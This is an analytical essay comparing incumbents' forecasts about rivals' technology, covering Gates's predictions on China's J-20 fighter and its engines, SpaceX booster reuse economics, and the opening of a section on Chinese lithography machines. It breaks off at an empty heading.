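Unlike Samsung and TSMC, which could buy their machines from the incumbents' own suppliers, Chinese aircraft builders could not buy American fighter technology, because the United States has barred arms sales to China since 1989. But they could buy engines from Russia. In 2009 the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, said that China would have no fifth-generation fighter by 2020. China's J-20 entered service at least two years before then. Its intended engine has taken much longer, and as of December 2026 it is unclear how many J-20s in service have it, if any.

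A fifth-generation fighter has a shape and skin that reflect very little radar, and its computers combine its sensor data into one picture for the pilot. The American F-22 can also supercruise, which means flying faster than sound without using an afterburner, a device that briefly adds thrust by burning extra fuel in the exhaust.

### What Gates predicted

Gates made the forecast while defending a budget cut. He wanted to stop building the F-22 at 187 aircraft and rely on the newer and cheaper F-35, but Congress was moving to pay for more F-22s. His case was stronger if a Chinese rival was still far off. The Air Force Association, which campaigns for the Air Force, called 187 a "budget-driven number" in its *AFA Rebuttal to Sec Gates' Speech* (2009) and put the military requirement at 243.

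In April 2009 Gates said he had seen intelligence that Russia would have an operational fifth-generation fighter in 2016 and China in 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo*. On June 1 he told airmen in Alaska that in 2020 the United States would have roughly 1,200 such fighters and "the Chinese will have zero." The magazine quotes him as saying China would have "a few hundred" by 2025. On July 16 he told the Economic Club of Chicago that China was "projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020" and would have "a handful" by 2025, against about 1,700 American ones. Inside Defense printed the same passage. Accounts of his figure for 2025 differ because he gave different figures in June and July.

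The April intelligence gave 2020 as the likely date of an operational aircraft, but the aircraft could easily have come a year or two earlier. By saying "zero," Gates treated this estimate as the earliest possible date.

The J-20 first flew on January 11, 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. The next month he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the flight had come six months to a year earlier than American intelligence had expected. According to CBS News, he now forecast that China might deploy 50 of the aircraft by 2020 and a couple of hundred by 2025.

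### Scoring the forecasts

*How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) dates the J-20's entry into service to late 2016, while *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) gives 2017. China does not publish the size of its J-20 fleet, so outsiders estimate it from serial numbers and satellite pictures of air bases. Newdick reports that Western sources put the number built at about 50 at the end of 2019, and that the defense publisher Janes counted about 195 in service in May 2024. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defense institute RUSI, estimates that about 300 were in service in mid-2025.

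The observer Andreas Rupprecht told Newdick that China had probably taken delivery of around 500 of the fighters by mid-2026. RUSI's production rate of about 120 a year would bring the total to only about 420. But RUSI also thinks many finished aircraft were still waiting to join their units in 2025, so the two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

The table compares Gates's forecasts with three others from *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), a staff study for a commission that advises Congress on China.

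| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Outcome | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | In service in 2015 | Late 2016 or 2017 | 1.1 |
| June 2009 | Gates, in Alaska | None in 2020 | About 50 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| June 2009 | Gates, in Alaska | "A few hundred" in 2025 | About 300 | About 1 |
| July 2009 | Gates, in Chicago | None by 2020 | About 50 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| July 2009 | Gates, in Chicago | "A handful" by 2025 | About 300 | 0.5 |
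| Nov. 2009 | He Weirong, Chinese air force general | In service in 2017–2019 | Late 2016 or 2017 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| May 2010 | Wayne Ulman, US air intelligence | In service around 2018 | Late 2016 or 2017 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Feb. 2011 | Gates, to the Senate | Perhaps 50 by 2020 | About 50 | About 1 |
| Feb. 2011 | Gates, to the Senate | A couple of hundred by 2025 | About 195 in May 2024 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

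The ratios for "none" use the date the J-20 entered service. If a prototype counts as an aircraft, the ratio falls to 0.14, because the first flight came 18 months after the Chicago speech. The last row has a range because one count, based on construction numbers, put the fleet at 200 by late 2022.

The original claim was wrong, but the revised one was nearly exact. Gates had an easier task in 2011 because a Chinese prototype already existed. He only had to estimate how long China would take to get from a prototype to a fleet, and the Americans had made that transition several times themselves. Still, the Office of Naval Intelligence had come within about two years of the right date in 1997, long before there was a prototype.

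In 2011 Gates himself compared the number of future J-20s with the number of American fifth-generation fighters, so he does not seem to have defined "fifth-generation" strictly enough to exclude the first J-20s. Someone could still defend the 2009 claim with a stricter definition, since RUSI calls the 50 or so J-20s that China had in 2020 "relatively immature," and many had an older type of Russian engine.

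### Whether he meant a disparity in numbers

The Washington Times (2011) reports that Gates gave a different defense on his way to Beijing in January 2011, saying he had predicted only "a vast disparity" in deployed fifth-generation aircraft in 2020 or 2025. He had compared the two fleets in both of his 2009 speeches, but he had also said that China would have no such aircraft in 2020. A reporter quoted in the Defense Writers Group's *China-Specific Content from Vice Admiral David J. Dorsett* (2011) remembered him giving the 2020 date several times, "and very emphatically."

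The disparity claim held in 2020, when the F-22s alone outnumbered the J-20s by more than three to one and the United States also had several hundred F-35s. The ratio then fell, although Gates had told his Chicago audience that after 2020 "the gap only widens." By 2024, when GAO counted about 630 American F-35s, the total American lead was about four to one. If China had 500 J-20s in mid-2026, the lead was probably down to about two to one.

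Part of Gates's error was overestimating the American fleet. The United States had perhaps 1,000 fifth-generation fighters at the end of 2025, far short of the 1,700 he expected, because F-35 production rose more slowly than planned. Worldwide totals also overstate American strength near China, because the United States keeps many of its aircraft far away. Newdick cites a forecast by an Air Force general, Doug Wickert, that by 2027 China would have five fifth-generation fighters for every three American ones based west of the international date line.

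### The engine lagged behind the airframe

China began work on the WS-10, its first modern fighter engine, in the 1980s. According to Collins and Erickson (2011), in *China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter*, the air force did not begin putting the engine in its J-10 fighters until late 2010. Collins and Erickson judged the WS-10 comparable to an American engine of the 1970s, or at best the 1980s. One of the first two J-20 prototypes apparently had a WS-10 and the other a Russian AL-31, which they took as a sign that someone in the program did not trust the Chinese engine.

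The first J-20s in service used versions of the AL-31. Later ones have an improved Chinese engine, the WS-10C, which China showed on the aircraft at an air show in 2021. China therefore took more than 30 years to get from the start of the WS-10 program to a domestic engine for its best fighter.

China has been developing the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, since the 1990s. Its designers aimed for 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the strongest WS-10s, and it should let the aircraft supercruise. A J-20A, the upgraded model, reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that when J-20As rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on December 4, 2026, the two that observers could identify still had WS-10s. He suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force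 may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

In 2011 Collins and Erickson called engines a "key bottleneck" and asked whether China could perfect the WS-15 by 2018, which it did not do. They also cited a Russian expert who thought the lack of a world-class engine would be a major barrier to building the J-20 in large numbers. This was wrong, because China built hundreds of J-20s with weaker engines. A short engine life is also less of a handicap to an air force than to an airline. An industry expert told Collins and Erickson that China could compensate by building many more engines and somewhat more aircraft, and could afford both.

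Airlines cannot do this, because an engine that needs frequent overhauls makes a passenger aircraft too expensive to run. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with the LEAP-1C, an engine from a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. The Chinese engine meant to replace it, the CJ-1000A, dates from around 2010 and had reached flight tests on a converted transport aircraft by 2023, but it has yet to carry passengers. This leaves the C919 exposed to export controls. In 2025 the US government suspended licenses for sending LEAP-1C engines to China, then restored them about a month later.

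### Inside the hot section

The hardest part of a jet engine to make is the hot section, the combustion chamber and the turbine behind it. Burning gas turns the turbine, which drives the compressor at the front. Hotter gas lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust, so designers raise the temperature as far as they can. In a modern fighter engine, the gas entering the turbine is above 1,600°C, while the nickel alloys in the blades begin to melt at around 1,300°C.

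Three techniques keep the blades solid:

- Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures a blade under load slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. To avoid boundaries, the caster draws the mold slowly out of the furnace so that one crystal grows through the whole blade.
- The blade is hollow. Cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside it and leaves through tiny holes, forming a thin protective layer over the surface.
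- A ceramic coating a fraction of a millimeter thick insulates the metal. It has to stay attached although metal and ceramic expand at different rates each time the engine heats up.

Small errors matter because a blade's life depends so strongly on its temperature. Engineers often estimate this with the Larson-Miller relation:

T × (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

Here T is the temperature of the metal in kelvins and t is the number of hours until it fails under a given load. If a blade lasts 1,000 hours at 1,300 K, it would last only about 450 hours at 1,320 K, according to the formula. A partly blocked cooling channel can easily make the metal 20 K hotter.

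The same relation lets engineers speed up some tests. A metal sample heated beyond its normal temperature fails sooner, and engineers can calculate from that how long it would last in normal use. This works less well for a complete engine, because extra heat can cause failures that would never happen in service and does not speed up every kind of wear equally. Engineers can also skip the gentle parts of a flight and repeat the takeoffs, or run several engines at once, though running more engines does not make each one wear faster. A fighter engine meant to last 4,000 hours would have to run nonstop for five and a half months to reach that age, and an airliner engine meant to last 20,000 hours would take more than two years. Real tests take longer because engineers keep stopping to inspect the parts. If a blade cracks near the end, they must change the design or the casting process and start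 the count of hours again.

This is why money and effort, which greatly shortened the Soviet bomb program, speed up engine development less. China can build more test stands and try several designs in parallel, but it can't do much to shorten each trial.

### What a rival can learn by looking

Much of a stealth fighter's ability to avoid radar comes from its shape, which is visible in photographs. Collins and Erickson thought the front of the J-20 looked like the F-22 and its main fuselage like an experimental Russian MiG. James Lewis's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, published by CSIS, lists possible sources besides photographs, including the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999 and stealth files that Chinese hackers allegedly took from a US Navy research site. Lewis does not claim to know whether either helped.

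China could study foreign jet engines far more closely than foreign stealth aircraft, yet it made slower progress on engines. It had owned AL-31 engines since the 1990s and could take one apart. Someone who cuts up a turbine blade can analyze its alloy and measure its cooling channels. But they can't learn from the blade how fast to draw the mold from the furnace, or which faults made the manufacturer scrap other blades from the same batch. Much of this process knowledge is tacit, as it is in making lithography machines.

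Working alongside foreigners can shorten this. Lewis describes a Shanghai plant where McDonnell Douglas assembled airliners in the early 1990s. Chinese staff photographed and measured the equipment when the plant was empty, but they also learned advanced practices just by working there, and took them to their own companies. By 2014, Lewis attributed China's improved weapons mainly to better manufacturing and access to foreign components and technology (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*).

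Stealth airframes also depend on process knowledge, so they differ less from engines than they seem to. Radar-absorbing coatings wear a little on every flight, and ground crews must keep repairing them. Outsiders can count J-20s but cannot measure how well their coatings work. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded the US Air Force in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over," but admitted that his service had had little chance to assess it.

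### Four weapons that surprised Americans

Chang and Dotson wanted to know whether the J-20 was part of a pattern. For four Chinese weapons that people had described as surprises, they compared what American officials and other observers had expected with what happened.

| Weapon | What Americans expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan-class submarine | No mention in the Pentagon's 2003 report | A photograph appeared online in July 2004 |
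| SC-19 anti-satellite missile | Officials knew about the program, and about possible test activity | It destroyed a Chinese satellite in January 2007 |
| DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile | Officials knew about the program by 2008 but expected slower progress | Operational in December 2010, according to US officials |
| J-20 fighter | First prototype tests in 2012 | First flight in January 2011 |

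They found "no universal trends." The submarine seems to have been a surprise, but the anti-satellite missile was not, except perhaps in its timing. Americans knew the DF-21D and the J-20 were coming but underestimated how quickly they would arrive. Vice Admiral David Dorsett, then head of US naval intelligence, said in January 2011 that the Americans had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would be ready.

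Chang and Dotson blame Chinese secrecy for some of this, but they also think analysts judged China's defense industry by its poor record in the 1980s and 1990s and paid too little attention to Chinese technical journals and other open sources. General He's forecast supports the last point. In November 2009 the general announced on Chinese state television that the new fighter would soon fly and would enter service in 2017 to 2019, which was more accurate than Gates's forecast in July.

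Chang and Dotson used only public sources, and "U.S. analysts" in their study includes journalists and academics. They also chose weapons already known as surprises, so their finding that Americans underestimated the pace of two of the four programs can't be used to estimate how often Americans make that mistake. Research on overconfidence among security officials is better suited to that question.

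### Does complexity protect the leader?

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money. This challenges the view, held by many scholars of international relations, that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it and so catch up quickly and cheaply. Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany, which was able to build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which has had difficulty matching American stealth fighters.

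Their explanation is that weapons have become more complex. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a copier faces a vast number of small problems that the drawings do not show. In War on the Rocks, they write that "extremely minor mistakes and imperfections" can make the whole system fail or expose the aircraft to the enemy. For example, if an aircraft needed 1,000 parts to work and each was 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would work at once only 37 percent of the time. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

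The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) suggests that the first mover's advantage in military technology may be growing. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), but the J-20 itself has since become a harder test of its argument. China had about 50 J-20s at the time of the debate and has built several hundred more. Western companies often say that by the time a rival has copied a product, they will have a newer one. Lewis argued in 2011 that this is less true of weapons, because the United States still relied on equipment from the 1980s and 1990s, which gave rivals time to catch up.

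A rough comparison of development times suggests that imitation saved China a few years at most, and only because it put the J-20 into service without its intended engine, the WS-15. The United States began the program that led to the F-22 in 1981 and put the aircraft into service 24 years later, in 2005. China had begun preliminary design of the J-20 by 1997 and took about 20 years to put it into service. The F-22 had its own engine from the start, and that engine had first flown in 1990. If the 2023 reports are right, no J-20 flew solely on WS-15 engines until that year.

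## Reusable rockets: Arianespace and SpaceX

Gates was forecasting when China would have something the United States had already built, but in 2013 Arianespace, the French company that sells launches on Europe's Ariane rockets, had to judge a rival's attempt at something new. The American company SpaceX wanted to land the first stage of an orbital rocket on its own engines and fly it again. An Arianespace executive called reusability "a dream." SpaceX landed a first stage in December 2015 and reflew one in March 2017.

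The first stage, or booster, is the large lower part of a rocket. It powers the early part of the launch and then drops away, and the second stage carries the satellite to orbit. Nearly all earlier boosters were discarded after one launch.

Arianespace was the incumbent in selling launches. Its chief executive put its share of the commercial market in 2013 at over 60 percent in Satellite Today's *The Evolution of a Launch Giant* (2014). But Arianespace had not reused a rocket itself when it doubted that a rival could. The American analysts who judged Soviet missile defense in 1957 also doubted that a rival could do something their own side had not done.

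### What Arianespace said

At a satellite industry forum in Singapore, a panel moderator asked Richard Bowles, Arianespace's regional director for Southeast Asia, how his company would compete with a $15 million launch. In a recording on Dailymotion, Bowles replies that SpaceX is doing very well but "primarily seems to be selling a dream." He says launches at $5 million or $15 million are part of that dream, and adds, "Personally, I think reusability is a dream." Asked what Arianespace would do if he woke up and found SpaceX there, he says that SpaceX's people are "not supermen, so whatever they can do, we can do."

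Bowles had spent his career in marketing and sales, according to APSCC, a satellite industry association. A forum full of satellite operators was a good place to discourage customers from waiting for cheaper rockets. His chief executive, Stéphane Israël, was more careful. Before SpaceX's first landing, Israël told a French parliamentary hearing that he fully expected SpaceX to recover a booster. Behind the Black's *Arianespace admits it is in a head-to-head competition with SpaceX* reports his two main doubts, that refurbishing a booster might cost too much compared with building a new one on an existing production line, and that operators might not trust a used rocket with a $200 million satellite.

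Others in Europe were more dismissive. In June 2016, Jean-Yves Le Gall, a former head of Arianespace who was running the French space agency at the time, said that six to nine months earlier many Europeans, including leading figures in the industry, had dismissed SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, as "just hot air." Advanced Television's *Musk "wake up call" to Europe's space industry* (2016) quotes the remark.

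"Reusability is a dream" could mean that nobody can land a booster, that nobody can refly one reliably, or that reuse cannot pay. A single landing refutes the first claim. Testing the second takes many flights, and testing the third requires cost data that companies mostly keep private.

### How a booster lands

When the stages separate, the booster is above most of the atmosphere and moving at several times the speed of sound. Small thrusters turn it so its engines point forward. The booster then fires some of its engines to slow down before it reaches thicker air, which would overheat it at full speed. It steers with fins as it falls. Near the ground, it fires one or more engines again and unfolds its legs. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) lists much the same steps for a Chinese booster, whose chief commander compared the landing to parking a car at high speed with only one try.

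The last burn is difficult because the booster is nearly empty, so even one Falcon 9 engine at its lowest setting produces more thrust than the booster's weight. The booster therefore cannot hover and has to reach zero speed just as it reaches the ground. If it stops too high, it starts to rise again.

Landing reduces the payload because the booster must save fuel for the return and carry legs and fins. Flying back to the launch site takes the most fuel, so SpaceX often lands boosters on a ship farther along the flight path. Even then, a Falcon 9 can send only about 5.5 tons toward geostationary orbit, one-third less than the 8.3 tons it can send when SpaceX discards the booster.

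### How many flights reuse needs to pay

In April 2016, days after SpaceX first landed a booster at sea, Tory Bruno gave his company's estimate of the savings from reusing boosters. Bruno ran United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that launched most American military satellites. According to FlightGlobal, he said that reusing the booster might cut the price of a launch by 25 to 30 percent if reuse itself cost nothing. Because reuse did cost money, he said, a booster would need about 10 reuses to break even and about 15 to be worthwhile.

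Musk answered this argument in an August 2020 tweet, which Inverse's *SpaceX* reproduces. He put the payload lost to reuse at less than 40 percent and recovery and refurbishment at less than 10 percent. He concluded that reuse was "roughly even with 2 flights, definitely ahead with 3."

A simple formula shows where they disagree:

cost per ton = (booster cost ÷ number of flights + cost of the rest + recovery and refurbishment) ÷ payload

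Suppose a new rocket costs $60 million to build and launch and carries 20 tons if the company discards the booster, or $3 million a ton. The SpaceX column below uses Musk's upper limits and takes the booster's share, 75 percent, from Fortune (2017). Like *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?*, it assumes that Musk's 10 percent refers to the overall cost. The ULA column uses Bruno's 30 percent for the booster. The article does not give his figures for lost payload and refurbishment, so the column assumes 20 percent and 7 percent, which lead to his answer of about 10.

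| | SpaceX's assumptions | ULA's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | $45 million | $18 million |
| Rest of the launch | $15 million | $42 million |
| Recovery and refurbishment, per flight | $6 million | $4.2 million |
| Payload when the booster lands | 12 tons | 16 tons |
| Cost per ton, 1 flight | $5.50 million | $4.01 million |
| 2 flights | $3.63 million | $3.45 million |
| 3 flights | **$3.00 million** | $3.26 million |
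| 10 flights | $2.13 million | **$3.00 million** |
| 15 flights | $2.00 million | $2.96 million |
| 37 flights | $1.85 million | $2.92 million |

The break-even point also has a formula of its own. If B is the booster's share of the cost of a throwaway launch, L the share of payload lost, and R recovery and refurbishment as a share of the same cost, then:

break-even flights = B ÷ (B − L − R)

The disagreement is mostly about B, the booster's share of the rocket's cost. Musk's penalties add up to 50 percent, nearly twice the 27 percent in the ULA column, yet his rocket breaks even much sooner because reusing its booster saves more. Reuse would pay on the second flight with a 75 percent booster and ULA's penalties, but never with a 30 percent booster and Musk's penalties. The result also depends on which of SpaceX's own figures is used. In 2018 Musk put the booster at about 60 percent of the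 cost, which moves break-even from three flights to six if the penalties are at his upper limits.

Both men may have been right about their own rockets. Falcon 9 has nine engines on its booster and only one on its second stage, so most of the hardware comes back. ULA charged more than $160 million for a typical Atlas V launch, and much of that paid for things other than the booster. The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012) found that discarded hardware made up about 70 percent of the recurring cost of American launches on average, with a range of 55 to 85 percent depending on the rocket.

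Cost per ton also understates the savings from reuse when a satellite weighs 12 tons or less, because the customer doesn't need the capacity lost when reuse lowers the payload limit from 20 tons to 12. For these satellites, on SpaceX's assumptions, reuse saves money from the second flight.

The example leaves out development costs, which had reached at least $1 billion for SpaceX by 2017, according to The Space Review. In the SpaceX column, flying each booster ten times saves $34.5 million a launch if the payload fits, so recovering $1 billion would take 29 launches. That is about two months at SpaceX's 2025 pace and about five years for a company that launches six times a year.

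### What SpaceX's flights settled

SpaceX designed the current version of its booster to fly at least ten times without major refurbishment, according to Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026). A booster first reached ten flights in May 2021. The record is now 37, set in August 2026, according to Mogg's *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected* (2026). Seven boosters had passed 25 flights by June 2026, according to *35次！SpaceX猎鹰9号火箭复用新纪录* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

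Falcon 9 flew 165 missions in 2025, roughly half of the world's orbital launches, and delivered its payload every time, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think reusable rockets are still experimental* (2026). This record answers Israël's doubt about reliability, though some customers remain cautious, and certain government contracts still exclude boosters that have flown more than five times.

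Bruno had not changed his mind by 2020. He told Aviation Week that nobody had shown landing to be economically sustainable "on a recurring basis" (quoted in Teslarati's *SpaceX competitor ULA CEO still questions the economic value of reusable rockets*). He also explained that year that his break-even figure of ten flights was an average for a whole fleet. SpaceX's best booster had then landed six times, so he was still right by his own test. SpaceX later passed ten comfortably, and the test no longer favored him. The actual break-even point remains uncertain because outsiders still depend largely on Musk's statements for the cost of refurbishment, but reuse would be losing money only if that point were far above Bruno's figure.

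Bruno planned instead to recover only the engines, which he expected to pay for itself after two reuses. A heat shield would protect the engines as they fell, a parachute would slow them, and a helicopter would catch them. He planned to introduce this system around 2024, but it still had not flown in August 2025, when NASASpaceflight (2025) reported that trials might begin in 2026 or 2027. Bruno resigned that December and joined Blue Origin, which lands its boosters.

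Bowles was right about the price. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $62 million in 2017 and has since raised that to about $70 million. SpaceX could lower its costs without passing the savings on to customers. According to *SpaceX Gaining Substantial Cost Savings From Reused Falcon 9*, Musk said at the time of the first reflight that the company had to recoup its "massive development costs."

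### Europe's choice of a throwaway rocket

European governments approved Ariane 6, a single-use rocket, in December 2014, a year before SpaceX first landed a booster. They had some reason to distrust reuse. In a talk translated by Satellite Observation (2018), the French space agency's director of launchers recalled that the Space Shuttle had given reuse "an extremely negative image." NASA had promised weekly Shuttle flights at $30 million each, but achieved about six a year at around $1 billion each.

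Europe also launched few rockets. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, who ran Ariane's manufacturer, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that with ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, he would build one rocket a year, which made no sense for a factory. This is a better argument than "a dream," because a factory costs nearly as much to keep open when it builds little. But Charmeau treated the number of launches as fixed. SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, its satellite internet network, which accounted for 54 of its first 67 launches in 2026. Europe had no comparable network to launch, so reuse could have been a poor investment for Arianespace even though it was a good one for SpaceX.

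The throwaway design did not make Ariane 6 quick to develop or cheap. Its first flight slipped from 2020 to July 2024. European Spaceflight's *Falcon 9 Galileo Launch Highlights Ariane 6 Failure* puts the rocket's subsidy at €350 million a year and says Europe had to launch two of its own navigation satellites on a Falcon 9 in April 2024. European leaders have since called the decision against reuse a mistake, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*.

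### Scoring the claims

None of these claims had a date, so none has a lead-time ratio.

| Claim | Speaker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk is "just hot air" | Unnamed Europeans, according to Le Gall | Failed for landing in December 2015 |
| Reusability is "a dream" | Bowles, 2013 | Failed by March 2017 on a technical reading, and some years later on an economic one |
| A $5 million or $15 million launch is "a dream" | Bowles, 2013 | Has held for Falcon 9's advertised price |
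| Landing needs about 10 reuses to break even | Bruno, 2016 | Number unconfirmed; SpaceX exceeded it |
| "Whatever they can do, we can do" | Bowles, 2013 | Open; Europe has no reusable orbital rocket |

The last row is the opposite of an infeasibility claim, and it may have done more harm, because an incumbent that expects to catch up whenever it needs to has little reason to start early. Bowles said Arianespace would "have to follow" if SpaceX's dream of reusable rockets came true, but 11 years after the first landing it has not done so. Xataka On's *12 Years After Mocking SpaceX's Reusable Rocket 'Dream'* describes a small reusable rocket that ArianeGroup, which builds Arianespace's rockets, is now developing.

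### SpaceX as the incumbent

Musk made a prediction about a rival in 2013, the same year as Bowles. NASA was looking for a tenant for a launch pad in Florida, and both SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's company, Blue Origin, wanted it. In an email to SpaceNews that September, Musk said he thought finding "unicorns dancing in the flame duct," the channel under the pad that carries away exhaust, was more likely than Blue Origin having a vehicle within five years that could carry astronauts and dock with the space station. SpaceX was already flying cargo to the station, though not yet people. Musk had an obvious interest in the answer, but he was right. Blue Origin first reached orbit in January 2025 and has still not docked with the station, so the ratio is already at least 2.6.

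In August 2026 the investment site 24/7 Wall St. wrote in *SpaceX Falcon 9 booster completes its 37th flight and landing* (2026) that the record 37th flight pushed SpaceX's cost per launch "further below anything rivals can match." That is plausible today, but the site didn't say how long the advantage would last, and rivals have begun to land boosters.

| Rocket | First booster landing | First reflight | Position in early December 2026 |
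|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | December 2015 | March 2017 | One booster has flown 37 times |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | November 2025 | April 2026 | Next flight planned for January 2027 |
| Long March 10B (Chinese state) | July 2026 | None | Reflight planned by the end of 2026 |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace, a private Chinese firm) | August 2026 | None | Reflight planned by February 2027 |

Blue Origin took almost ten years longer than SpaceX to land an orbital booster, although in November 2015 it had landed a smaller rocket that only reached the edge of space. It reflew an orbital booster five months after its first landing, compared with 15 months for SpaceX. But the reflight left its satellite in the wrong orbit, as Wicho (2026) reports in *Falla el tercer lanzamiento de un New Glenn de Blue Origin*, and in May 2026 another New Glenn exploded on its pad during a test. Reuters reported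 that repairs had delayed the next flight to January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

China was the first to recover a booster on a rocket's maiden flight, with the Long March 10B, according to *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026). A ship caught the booster in a net, which saves the weight of landing legs. A Zhuque-3 booster landed on legs in the desert 40 days later. *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that neither booster has flown again.

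Two American companies and two Chinese organizations have landed an orbital booster at least once. Only SpaceX and Blue Origin have reflown one, and only SpaceX does so routinely. SpaceX had made 532 successful landings by the day Blue Origin made its first.

LandSpace is working on the refurbishment costs that Israël questioned. It puts the booster at about 70 percent of Zhuque-3's build cost, close to Fortune's figure for Falcon 9, so with Musk's upper limits reuse would pay off by the fourth flight. Chu (2026) reports in *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* that all nine engines from the recovered booster passed their ground tests in November 2026. Jiao Yamin, a LandSpace manager, said the hardest decision had been how far to take the engines apart. Each unnecessary inspection adds to the cost, but knowledge of which to skip "only comes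 from real flight data," and SpaceX has far more of that data than LandSpace.

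## Lithography machines: ASML and China

A company that builds lithography machines needs a chipmaker to run them on real wafers, often for years, whereas LandSpace can collect flight data by launching its own rockets. Chinese chipmakers have preferred to buy from ASML. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that without EUV machines China would lag 10 to 15 years behind the West. It has since emerged that China has a prototype that produces EUV light, and a Chinese company has begun to make immersion DUV machines. As of December 2026 nobody has reported volume chip production on either, so most claims about Chinese lithography remain unresolved.

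### How DUV machines reach 7 nm

A lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern. A lens shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a film that reacts to light. This formula gives the finest pattern of lines the machine can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from the center of one line to the center of the next. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

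The best DUV machines use a laser with a wavelength of 193 nm. With air between the lens and the wafer, NA reaches about 0.93, which puts the limit at 52 nm. An immersion machine fills the gap with water, which raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nm, or about 38 nm in practice. But in TSMC's 7 nm process, the half-pitch is 20 nm for the finest wires and 15 nm for the transistor fins.

Chipmakers close this gap by multipatterning, which forms one layer through several rounds of printing and etching. They may print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the rest in the spaces between. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometers. They can also print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the line, leaving the film as two thinner lines. Repeating the process makes four. This method avoids most of the alignment problem,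 but it produces only regular stripes, so the chipmaker needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure ruins 1 percent of the chips. With one exposure per layer, 90 percent of the chips survive, compared with 67 percent with four. Four exposures also take four times as much machine time, so a factory that relies on multipatterning needs more machines for the same output.

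### How EUV works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can print lines with a half-pitch of about 13 nm. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 falling droplets of tin per second, each about 25 microns wide, which turns them into a plasma that emits EUV. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of EUV light, so after 11 reflections about 2 percent reaches the wafer. The photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's first EUV machines for volume production, in 2017, had a source of about 250 watts and could process about 125 wafers an hour.

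Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote with the publication The Substrate in June 2026. A subsidiary of the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and supplies EUV optics only to ASML.

### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

In the 1990s the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon were ahead of ASML in lithography. In *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sterling attributes ASML's later dominance in DUV to two decades of steady improvement in yield and throughput. One such improvement was a machine that measures one wafer while it exposes another. Canon never sold immersion machines in quantity, and Nikon had only 1.3 percent of that market in 2024.

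Both companies did early research on EUV but gave up before they had a commercial product. Development took too long for most companies to bear. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, dates the first phase of research to 1981. ASML began shipping demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), ASML spent over €6 billion on EUV in 17 years. Intel, TSMC and Samsung wanted the machines, so they bought shares in ASML and helped pay for the research.

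Nikon and Canon had decades of experience and faced no export controls, so their failure is good evidence that EUV is very hard. It is weaker evidence that China will fail, because the Chinese government is willing to fund the work without expecting a profit, which a company can't do.

### What ASML's leaders have said

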